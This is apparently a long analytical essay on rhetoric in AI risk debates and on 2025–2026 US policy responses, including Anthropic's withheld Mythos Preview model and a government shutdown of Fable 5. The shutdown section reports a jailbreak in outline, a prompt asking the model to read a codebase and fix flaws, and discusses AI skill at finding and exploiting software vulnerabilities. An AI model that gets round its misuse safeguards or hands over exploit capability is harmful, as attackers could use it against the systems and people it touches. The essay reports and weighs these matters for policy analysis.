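| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear robots | Optimists | 2 | 2 |
| Talk of extinction comes from status anxiety | Optimists | 1 | 1 |
| Talk of doom resembles a religion | Optimists | 1 | 1 |

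Few entries in the full list tried to explain why the other side held its views. Optimists traced the fear to fiction, status or religion in about 4 percent of their 101 entries, and pessimists blamed complacency or denial in about 5 percent of their 115.

The entries also differ in how much a listener can check. The status argument is that prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people around and feel threatened by a machine that might be smarter. This is plain Bulverism, since it explains a belief by its holders' motives and gives a listener no evidence about AI to check. The comparison with religion is partly a complaint about evidence. The speaker says that believers in doom make something up when asked how it would happen, and a listener can read the proposed mechanisms and judge whether that is true.

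The pessimists mostly cite denial to predict that people who avoid thinking about an unsettling risk will take precautions too late. They can predict this without claiming that any particular doubter's argument is wrong. Citing denial becomes pathologizing when speakers use it as their answer to a doubter, as Jack Clark did in parts of his Berkeley speech.

The true frequency of gibes is probably higher. Guests were talking to a host who let them explain themselves at length, with no opponent to provoke them. The models were instructed to keep a guest's reasoning about AI and leave out digressions, so they would drop a passing gibe. Some gibes also appear only within other arguments. For example, Andreessen's case against extinction risk includes the premise that untestable claims are "unfalsifiable religious speculation", and the list has a separate entry for the complaint that doom claims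 are unfalsifiable.

Two doctoral students checked the models' work and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they compared the chains with the models' summaries, not with what the guests had said. Some counts were as low as one or two, so a single mistake could double a count or reduce it to zero. The figures are good evidence that long interviews contain much more argument about AI than about opponents' minds, but weak evidence about which insult is more common.

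### Witnesses and senators

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach worked alone, labelling passages of about three lines and grouping them into themes. She gives examples of each theme instead of counts, so her paper shows that a theme was present but not how common it was.

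Leach found three themes that industry witnesses used and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. She argues that senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Dick Durbin was more careful and spoke of AI's potential and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

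Both senators and witnesses used the language of inevitability. Leach pairs Dally's remark about the genie with one from Senator Cory Booker: "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Booker said this at the first hearing and Dally did not testify until the third, so Booker cannot have taken the phrase from that testimony. It is a cliché that either could have picked up anywhere.

Dally's reason was that AI algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world "at the press of a button". That is a good argument that nobody can recall existing AI, but a poor one against limiting the next, larger model. Training that model takes thousands of chips, which Dally's own company makes and which, unlike software, can't be sent electronically.

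Blumenthal gave the clearest example of a legislator reasoning from the belief that AI development is inevitable. At the second hearing, he mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that this belief had led Blumenthal to treat a law slowing AI as impossible.

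She is partly right. Blumenthal was asked whether Congress should adopt a proposal, and he predicted that it would not happen, although he was one of the people who could have made it happen. The proposal had been heard, but his reply addressed its chances, not its merits. Two of that day's three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so he could have asked them to defend it.

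But Blumenthal did not say that all regulation was futile. He complained of a gold rush with no rules or law enforcers, so he presumably wanted some.

The evidence of industry influence is thinner than Leach suggests. She says that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but in her own list she gives only eight of the 21 witnesses a plain industry label. Three more have a mixed label, including Bengio, a leading safety advocate. The grandest talk of benefits came from Russell, who also warns about AI, rather than from a company. He put the value of success at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

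Leach also sees a contradiction when industry witnesses say both that AI is unstoppable and that careless regulation would stall it. But the two claims are compatible, since the first is a futility claim and the second a jeopardy claim. Her criticism of Altman is better. He described a choice between releasing powerful systems gradually and building one in secret before "dropping it on the world all at once", and she points out that he left out the option of not building it.

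### Did executives become more dismissive?

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked at how people who run or fund AI companies answer criticism in writing. He started with 19 executives and investors and found 32 essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words. He kept two texts each from the seven who had written most, including Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Google's Sundar Pichai. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

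He labelled their sentences by hand. Four labels cover ways of brushing off a concern:

- *Deflection* changes the subject, shifts the blame or attacks the critic.
- *Dismissal* puts the concern down to ignorance or fear-mongering without refuting it.
- *Minimization* treats the concern as rare, minor or exaggerated.
- *Reframing* presents it as harmless or even good.

Other labels mark what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. He combines them into a score per 1,000 words, counting the stronger labels double and sentences that go against the doctrine as negative. For example, in a 2,000-word text, six sentences calling technology the engine of progress (weight 2) and four putting efficiency first (weight 1) add (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 8 points to the score.

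Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai's score rose from slightly below zero in 2020 to strongly positive in 2025. Four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns came after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Pérez-Urbina sees this as a reaction against the talk of safety that dominated early 2023.

His figures do not establish that dismissal grew. Ten of the 14 texts date from after the launch, so a random choice of five would include at least four post-launch texts about 55 percent of the time. Andreessen's manifesto was by far the most dismissive text, but a single text cannot establish a trend.

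The changes in individual authors' scores are also hard to interpret because the occasions differed. Pichai's earlier piece was a newspaper article on why Google thought AI needed regulation, while his later one was a blog post about a summit that promoted investment and innovation. Amodei's earlier text was a speech to a safety summit about his company's safety policy, and his later one was an essay about AI's benefits. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience more than a change in the authors' views.

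The evidence is stronger for a pattern that did not depend on a text's date. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then moved on to managing it, justifying it or proposing a technical remedy. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks.

But the scoring may exaggerate the habit. An author who answers a concern can refute it, justify the risk, or propose a technical or non-technical remedy, and only the non-technical remedy lowers the score. An executive who used good data to refute a false alarm would look more attached to the doctrine. So would one who proposed better monitoring software for a model that deceives its users, though many safety advocates want such software. Similarly, "This failure is rare" counts as minimization whether the failure happens once in ten uses or once in ten million.

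The rules also exclude interviews and short posts, so Huang and Elon Musk do not appear, although Huang made his sharpest remarks about other people's motives in interviews. A better test of whether executives have become more dismissive would compare how the same people answer similar questions about risk in a setting that recurs every year, such as a company's annual conference.

### Three manifestos and the decisions of governments

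Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* used the smallest sample of these studies and drew the broadest conclusions. It examined one manifesto from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem*, which warns of extinction; Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms to marginalised communities. The comparison was qualitative and covered what each text implies about the future, society, science and human control.

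They conclude that all three treat the future as settled unless people follow the author's advice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments build an "off switch". Andreessen expects free markets and technology to bring abundance unless regulators get in the way. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

This resemblance is real, and it matches Hirschman's observation that reformers and their opponents both threaten disaster. But calling it determinism confuses two claims. Someone who says disaster will follow unless governments act is saying that policy matters enormously, which is the opposite of saying the outcome is inevitable. Andreessen's text comes closest to pathologizing, since by the researchers' account he dismisses critics in it as "Luddites" or "communists".

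The link to governments is looser still. Bareis and Katzenbach's study of national AI strategies, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, found that China, the United States, France and Germany all describe AI as inevitable and disruptive, which is useful evidence that the idea reaches official documents. Oldenburg and Papyshev go further and see determinism in particular rules, citing the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 US executive order that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

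Anyone who writes a safety rule has to anticipate what might go wrong, and European law sorted medical devices by risk long before the AI debate. A resemblance between a rule and a manifesto is therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other. The researchers concede that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest studying this through interviews.

Advocates of what they call pragmatic governance want governments to run pilot schemes, record the harms that occur and adjust the rules. The main difficulty with this approach, which also divides Yampolskiy and LeCun, is that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. The advocates reply that most AI failures so far have been small enough to observe and correct. Their position relies on a forecast that this will continue, which they admit is an open question.

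### What labels cannot settle

The labels in these studies record which rhetorical moves occur, who makes them and which moves appear together. Two people could agree on every label and still disagree about whether a witness was right, because checking a claim takes facts from outside the text. Most of these studies did not look for such facts. When a researcher calls a claim a misunderstanding anyway, the judgement rests on the researcher's own view of AI.

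Leach is open about her own view of AI. Her title refers to "(mis)understandings", and she states as fact that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy". That claim is very hard to reconcile with models that solve long-open mathematical problems. If it is wrong, some of what she treats as hype may have been accurate. That error would not affect her record of who said what, which anyone can check against the transcripts and recordings she links to.

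Pérez-Urbina describes himself as a concerned techno-optimist and calls his paper an "anti-TSD piece", after the initials of the doctrine he criticises. He compares the doctrine to a pathogen that can "infect" well-intentioned people, and his method to a doctor's diagnostic tests. He therefore treats a view he opposes as a disease, although his own labels include one for dismissing critics as ignorant or fearful. This doesn't affect his counts, but the counts deserve more weight than the diagnosis.

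Koçak and colleagues avoid the problem by not judging whether any premise is true. However, they used three language models as readers, and two came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products and warnings are part of the dispute. There is no sign that this skewed the results. They have published their instructions and code, so another team could repeat the work with different models to see whether the proportions change.

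None of these studies makes the comparison needed to show that rhetoric changed a decision. Suppose 20 percent of senators' speeches on AI called it unstoppable before a set of hearings, and afterwards the share was 40 percent among senators who attended and 35 percent among those who did not. The hearings could then account for about 5 points of the 20-point rise among those who attended, and even that might only mean that the senators who chose to attend were already changing their minds. Researchers would also have to track the same senators' amendments and votes, because a politician can call AI unstoppable in a speech and still vote to regulate it.

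## How AI warnings were received in 2025 and 2026

Votes, vetoes and government orders leave a public record of how officials respond to a warning, and that record is unusually full for two recent ones. Safety advocates warned that the companies building the most powerful models need binding rules, and in April 2026 Anthropic warned that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release.

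### California tries twice

California's SB 1047, which much of the industry fought in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. Because this perversity claim included a mechanism, people could argue about whether the mechanism was real.

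A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest developers. His objection to the first bill applies almost equally to the second, so it can't be the main reason one failed and the other became law. The bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 requires published safety protocols and reports of serious incidents, but not the first bill's audits or off switch. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended similar transparency rules. Anthropic's support probably helped as well.

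California officials had experts assess the warning, then acted on a reduced version of it. The fight over SB 1047 may have contributed to the reduction, though a cheaper bill backed by a large developer would have had better odds of passing in any year.

### Losing the race with China

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the 2025 federal budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 against it. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about frontier models, because the ban covered laws on nearly every subject. A senator could have rejected it to protect children from chatbots without having any opinion about superintelligence.

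President Trump then tried an executive order. A draft leaked, and opposition in Congress, some of it Republican, delayed the order. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the version he signed on December 11, unlike the draft, limited its call for a federal law to override state ones. Another law firm, DWT (2025), describes the order's purpose as making sure that the United States "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state rules. DWT expected the states to challenge any concrete steps.

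Sacks, still the White House's AI adviser, argued for the order at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, he feared a "fit of pessimism" and worried that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race". He called the country's gloom about AI a self-inflicted injury.

"Fit" is mild pathologizing, because it treats an opinion about AI as a passing mood. The rest is a jeopardy claim, but its figure of 1,200 counts laws and doesn't measure how much they delay development. A law that makes a company publish a document it has already written takes up almost none of its time. Sacks's other example was Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres, which could slow development a great deal because developers need the computing power. By grouping both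 as pessimism, Sacks made the publication rule look as dangerous as the moratorium.

He also left out the comparison with China's own rules. China's laws on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than the American ones, as Kahn points out, and its models have kept improving. That doesn't prove that all rules are harmless, but it does mean that the number of rules is a bad guide to which country is ahead.

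The race argument succeeded with the president but failed in the Senate. The simplest explanation is that senators, unlike White House advisers, answer to voters who worry about AI. Bove notes that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had also called for limits on data centres, and that members of both parties on a House committee agreed about the risks of exposing children to AI.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

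On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

The company claimed a large improvement in two skills, both of which an attacker needs. The first is finding flaws, for example by reading code to find a line that would let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. The second is exploiting a known flaw, which means working out the exact input that turns corrupted memory into control of the machine.

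Many skeptics thought the warnings were a sales technique. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, quoted one who said the report "smells overhyped" and accused the company of planting seeds "in the hype garden". The same commentator complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear what part humans had played in finding the flaws. The accusation of hype would apply to any impressive announcement, but the complaint about access was fair, and more testing could answer it. Marcus himself added that an AI system need not be AGI to cause harm.

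Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. This was a much better reply, because it would have been wrong if the scores had been different.

### What the outside tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute published the first independent check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It describes the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast. The biggest gains were in multi-step simulated attacks.

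In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought the public evidence together by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have predicted a model this good in about November. The margin of error is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

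The jump does not depend only on the index scores that come from developers' own reports, which a skeptic may reasonably discount. In Cooling Tower, one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

The skeptics who had cited GPT-5.5 were partly right. Testers had first examined an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to show the difference between the models, and harder ones appeared only later.

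The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, so the graph cannot show how much of the increase came from a better model. If they tripled their spending and the new model found 20 percent more flaws per dollar, they would find 3.6 times as many flaws, which is almost exactly the May figure. They would get the same total if spending stayed flat and the model found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar.

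Two further pieces of evidence favour the skeptics. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, used Mythos Preview and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but Mozilla had joined Anthropic's programme, so it was not neutral.

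Epoch AI concludes that the Mythos family's hacking ability is not just hype, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had made an alarming video about the model within days of its announcement. When challenged about the video, he put himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* His estimate was about right for finding flaws but too cautious for exploiting them.

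Accusing Anthropic of marketing by fear was therefore a poor substitute for testing the model. Half of the company's claim held up well and half remained in doubt, and nobody could have worked out which half was which by judging its motives.

### An executive order and a shutdown

The Trump administration had come to office promising to leave AI developers alone, and it revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in its first week. After the Mythos announcement, officials drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. Executives had been invited to the signing, but according to Lawfare it fell through hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks, who had by then left government, and other technology leaders. The most prominent public objection was that the order would slow American companies in the race with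 China. A narrower worry was that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on June 2. It cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30 and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is the clearest sign in either case that opponents changed a policy, though it is unclear whether they did so through their arguments or their access to the president.

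Ten days later, the worry about licensing came true through export controls instead. On June 9, Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5, a related model with safeguards against misuse, to everyone. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

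The two sides then switched roles. Sacks said for the government that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that amounted to "the operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, which had spent two months warning about such abilities, said the danger was minor.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique at issue consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic argued that treating this as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer.

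Anthropic's April warning and June statement are compatible. The first was about a model without strong safeguards, and the second was about what one jailbreak could extract from a model that had them. The timing still gives some reason for suspicion, because the company called its technology dangerous when the warning brought publicity and safe when it was losing customers to a ban. Anthropic and Sacks also described the jailbreak differently, and Epoch AI's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws shows why that matters. Anthropic said it helped to find flaws, a skill in which the new models' advantage is doubtful. Sacks said it helped to make a weapon, which is closer to exploiting flaws, where their advantage is large. Demonstrating the jailbreak to independent testers could have shown which description was right, but the government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic says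 it received only verbal evidence.

Amazon's part deserves some weight because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so a report that led to a recall was against Amazon's financial interest. However, Amazon also sells its own models, which weakens this argument.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a Facebook post in which Yann LeCun instead blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." His explanation has some merit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, condemned the order but agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature". However, LeCun's explanation does not refute the warning, because a true warning can also lead to a clumsy government response, and his quoted criticism does not depend on how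 Mythos scored.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and customers began to get the models back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), which calls the result a fragile truce.

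By then OpenAI had changed its plans. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Altman said publicly that the government had asked for the limit. Approval for a general release came around July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The Center is left-leaning, but the R Street Institute likewise called the Fable directive the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. In early August the administration reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" that the order had called for, but it still had not published the framework when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* in October.

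### Why the government acted

Several explanations fit the shutdown, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | Similar limits on any model with similar hacking skill | OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6, but at the government's request and without an order |
| National security | Restrictions that last until defences improve | An official gave this reason, and controls ended after security commitments, but allies lost access too |
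| A grudge against Anthropic | Harsh treatment of one company only | Only Anthropic received an order, but the government lifted it in under three weeks |
| Electoral politics | A public display of toughness before the November elections | The government kept the later framework secret |

The capability explanation accounts well for the timing. An administration opposed to regulation began drafting an order soon after a model showed a new level of skill, and it would have had little reason to do so if a test had found no jump. The explanation accounts less well for the method, a shutdown that former White House adviser Dean Ball called "baffling" because the same administration had loosened limits on selling advanced chips to China.

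Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites Axios for the official's reason, which was that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is consistent with the length of the shutdown, but less so with cutting off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

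The grudge against Anthropic is documented. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the June order proved that throwing the company out had been right. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues more broadly that the June 2 order reflects Trump's preference for wide personal discretion over fixed rules in every field, not a change of heart about AI risk. The secrecy of the framework supports that reading.

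Based on this evidence, Washington probably turned to frontier models because of Mythos's ability, and politics explains much of how it treated Anthropic, though neither conclusion is certain.

Two cases cannot isolate the effect of rhetoric. Opponents talked about pessimism and the race with China before the Senate's 99–1 vote, before the government shortened its review period and before the shutdown, and the three results have little in common. The evidence about AI and the officials in charge also changed, and elections drew nearer. The cases are not independent either, since Sacks, Anthropic and the White House appear in both. The closest comparison is between Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, two strong models released within three weeks of each other. Anthropic, which critics accused of fear-mongering, received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. But only Anthropic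 had a pending lawsuit against the Pentagon and a reported jailbreak, so the accusation may have made no difference.

### A "DMV for AI"

In August, Amodei defended Anthropic's support for regulation, and Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said that China would not accept the same limits.

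The prediction depends on how long the delay lasts. GPT-5.6 had waited about 12 days, and Fable 5 had been offline for 19. The June order allowed a wait of up to 30 days, which would shorten the seven-month American lead over China by at most a month. With a fixed wait, that loss doesn't grow with each new model, because developers can train the next one while officials test the last.

Queues do damage when they grow. If an agency can test 10 models a month and companies submit 12, the queue grows by two a month. After a year, 24 models are waiting, and a new one waits 2.4 months. Sacks would be right about an agency like that. The remedy is to hire more testers or to exempt weaker models, as some rules Anthropic has favoured do.

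Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Centralization is a serious concern, but it applied at least as strongly to the existing arrangement as to a new agency. By then the government had decided when two companies could release their best models, under rules it would not publish. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal to the courts would guard against such abuses better than either a secret framework or no rules.

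The shutdown also put American leadership at risk in a way missing from the talk of queues, because allies who fear another sudden cut-off have a reason to buy elsewhere. Kahn mentions a Financial Times report that Britain had begun, partly because of the June order, to study what losing access to American models would cost its economy. A predictable testing period would worry allies less.

Amodei was least convincing when he answered the charge that his warnings had turned Americans against AI. He blamed "a crisis of trust" and said that companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, such as curing cancer. This explanation is plausible and concedes a failure to his critics, but he gave no more evidence for it than Gavin Baker had given for blaming him.

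### The November elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI does not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to candidates who used voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The two accounts differ less than they appear to because, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, AI probably touched on issues that did move votes, including the economy and anger about corruption.

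The firmest evidence comes from local votes, in which more than 30 measures restricting data centres passed. These measures concerned buildings near people's homes and the land and electricity they use, so someone could support one without having heard of Mythos. The votes show that the public wants limits on the industry, but not that it accepts a particular claim about what AI can do.

Hashim also reports that political groups funded by the AI industry did badly while those favouring safety rules did very well, and he expects members of Congress to fear the industry less. The industry's largest group, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. That defeat is weak evidence about the effect of the group's money or message, because the election was a landslide in which most Republicans in close races lost, whoever supported them.

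Hashim nonetheless thinks that strong legislation has become much more likely. He suspects that Congress will pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, which would go further than the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed. Such a bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and Irwin and her colleagues add that the winning Democrats disagree with one another about AI. If a bill does reach a hearing, its sponsors will be able to cite better test results than California's legislators could in 2024.

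## Capability claims checked against results

Test scores settled part of the argument over Mythos Preview's hacking ability. They settle less in disputes about what AI can do in general, because a skeptic can answer that the test never measured intelligence, and a booster can answer that it measured everything. Morris would classify the first reply as Denial and the second as Hype, though either can be right. Both sides have also made claims with specific dates or numbers, and many of those can now be checked.

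### Redefining intelligence after each success

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. People who then stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence had good reason to, because they had learned that a program could play at that level without general intelligence.

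Boosters call this kind of revision *moving the goalposts*. The revision is a distortion when someone sets a new standard only after a machine has met the old one, gives no reason for the change, and would change the standard again if a machine met the new one.

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly AI systems can meet a standard. François Chollet designed them around puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to play unfamiliar games with no instructions, working out the rules and the goal itself. People can solve all of the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026). The table shows later results. The adapted setup lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

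| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Within six months, new results showed that the March scores were not proof that current AI cannot learn a new game. ARC Prize also reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the September model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

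The foundation is building ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. This is a new goalpost, but an honest one, because the foundation has always described its tests as a measure of whatever gap remains between AI and people. A skeptic who cites low scores on ARC-AGI-4 next year should also be able to say what the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

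Skeptics can protect themselves from the charge of moving the goalposts by committing to a standard early. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI would manage a list of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The list is fixed, so Marcus can't swap in harder tasks later. In September 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, he knew of no AI that had done any of them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he also accepted reports that the model was a real advance. He said he was vindicated by its building symbolic models of games, a technique he had recommended for nearly a decade.

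### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So "it predicts the next word" fairly describes how the model produces text. Saying it "only" predicts the next word implies a limit on what the model can do that doesn't follow from this description.

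The correct continuation of the text "4,817 × 6,093 =" is 29,349,981, and a model that has never seen this calculation can predict it reliably only by working it out somehow. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people mocked models a few years ago for getting such calculations wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. People could say "it only predicts the next word" as easily after the proof as when models were failing at multiplication, so the phrase fails the reversal question.

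It is also an outdated account of training. Developers still begin by training a model to continue text, but they then train it further by rewarding answers that work.

The phrase is useful when it explains a particular error. A model that invents a reference has produced a plausible title and author, so the user knows what kind of mistake to check for. The phrase is also a reasonable answer to someone who concludes from a chatbot's warm tone that it has feelings, since a chatbot can produce warm text whether or not it feels anything.

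### Solving and understanding in mathematics

Djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Experts had not expected this. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of OpenAI's October results "complete science fiction".

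Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general statement) made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support playing down AI's results on the grounds that it is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast enough search might find.

A more serious objection is that solving a problem is different from understanding it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 AI-written manuscripts "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it. They published the same argument with Alan Perlis in 1979, so they can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. Bessis (2026) also put understanding above theorems in *The fall of the theorem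 economy*, published in April, before the release.

But an argument about the purpose of mathematics is not evidence of what the models can do. DeMillo and Lipton could have made most of their argument even if every manuscript had been perfect. Two of their points are easier to check. They say that a flood of papers will use up mathematicians' limited attention, which would be true if good results went unread. They also worry about specification. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement is what mathematicians intended. A person can check this by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

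Other critics said that the results had no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson acknowledged that he knew of no direct application, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. Historical precedent supports him, but his prediction can't be proven wrong because he gives no date or number.

Boosters can mislead with the same results by leaving out the number of attempts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model fully or partially solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6 percent of those it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent. Solving 234 open problems is still astonishing, but a mathematician deciding whether to give the model a problem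 would want to know the 6 percent figure.

### One score read as general ability

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9 percent score in saying that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also declared the start of the AGI era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A *harness* is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers.

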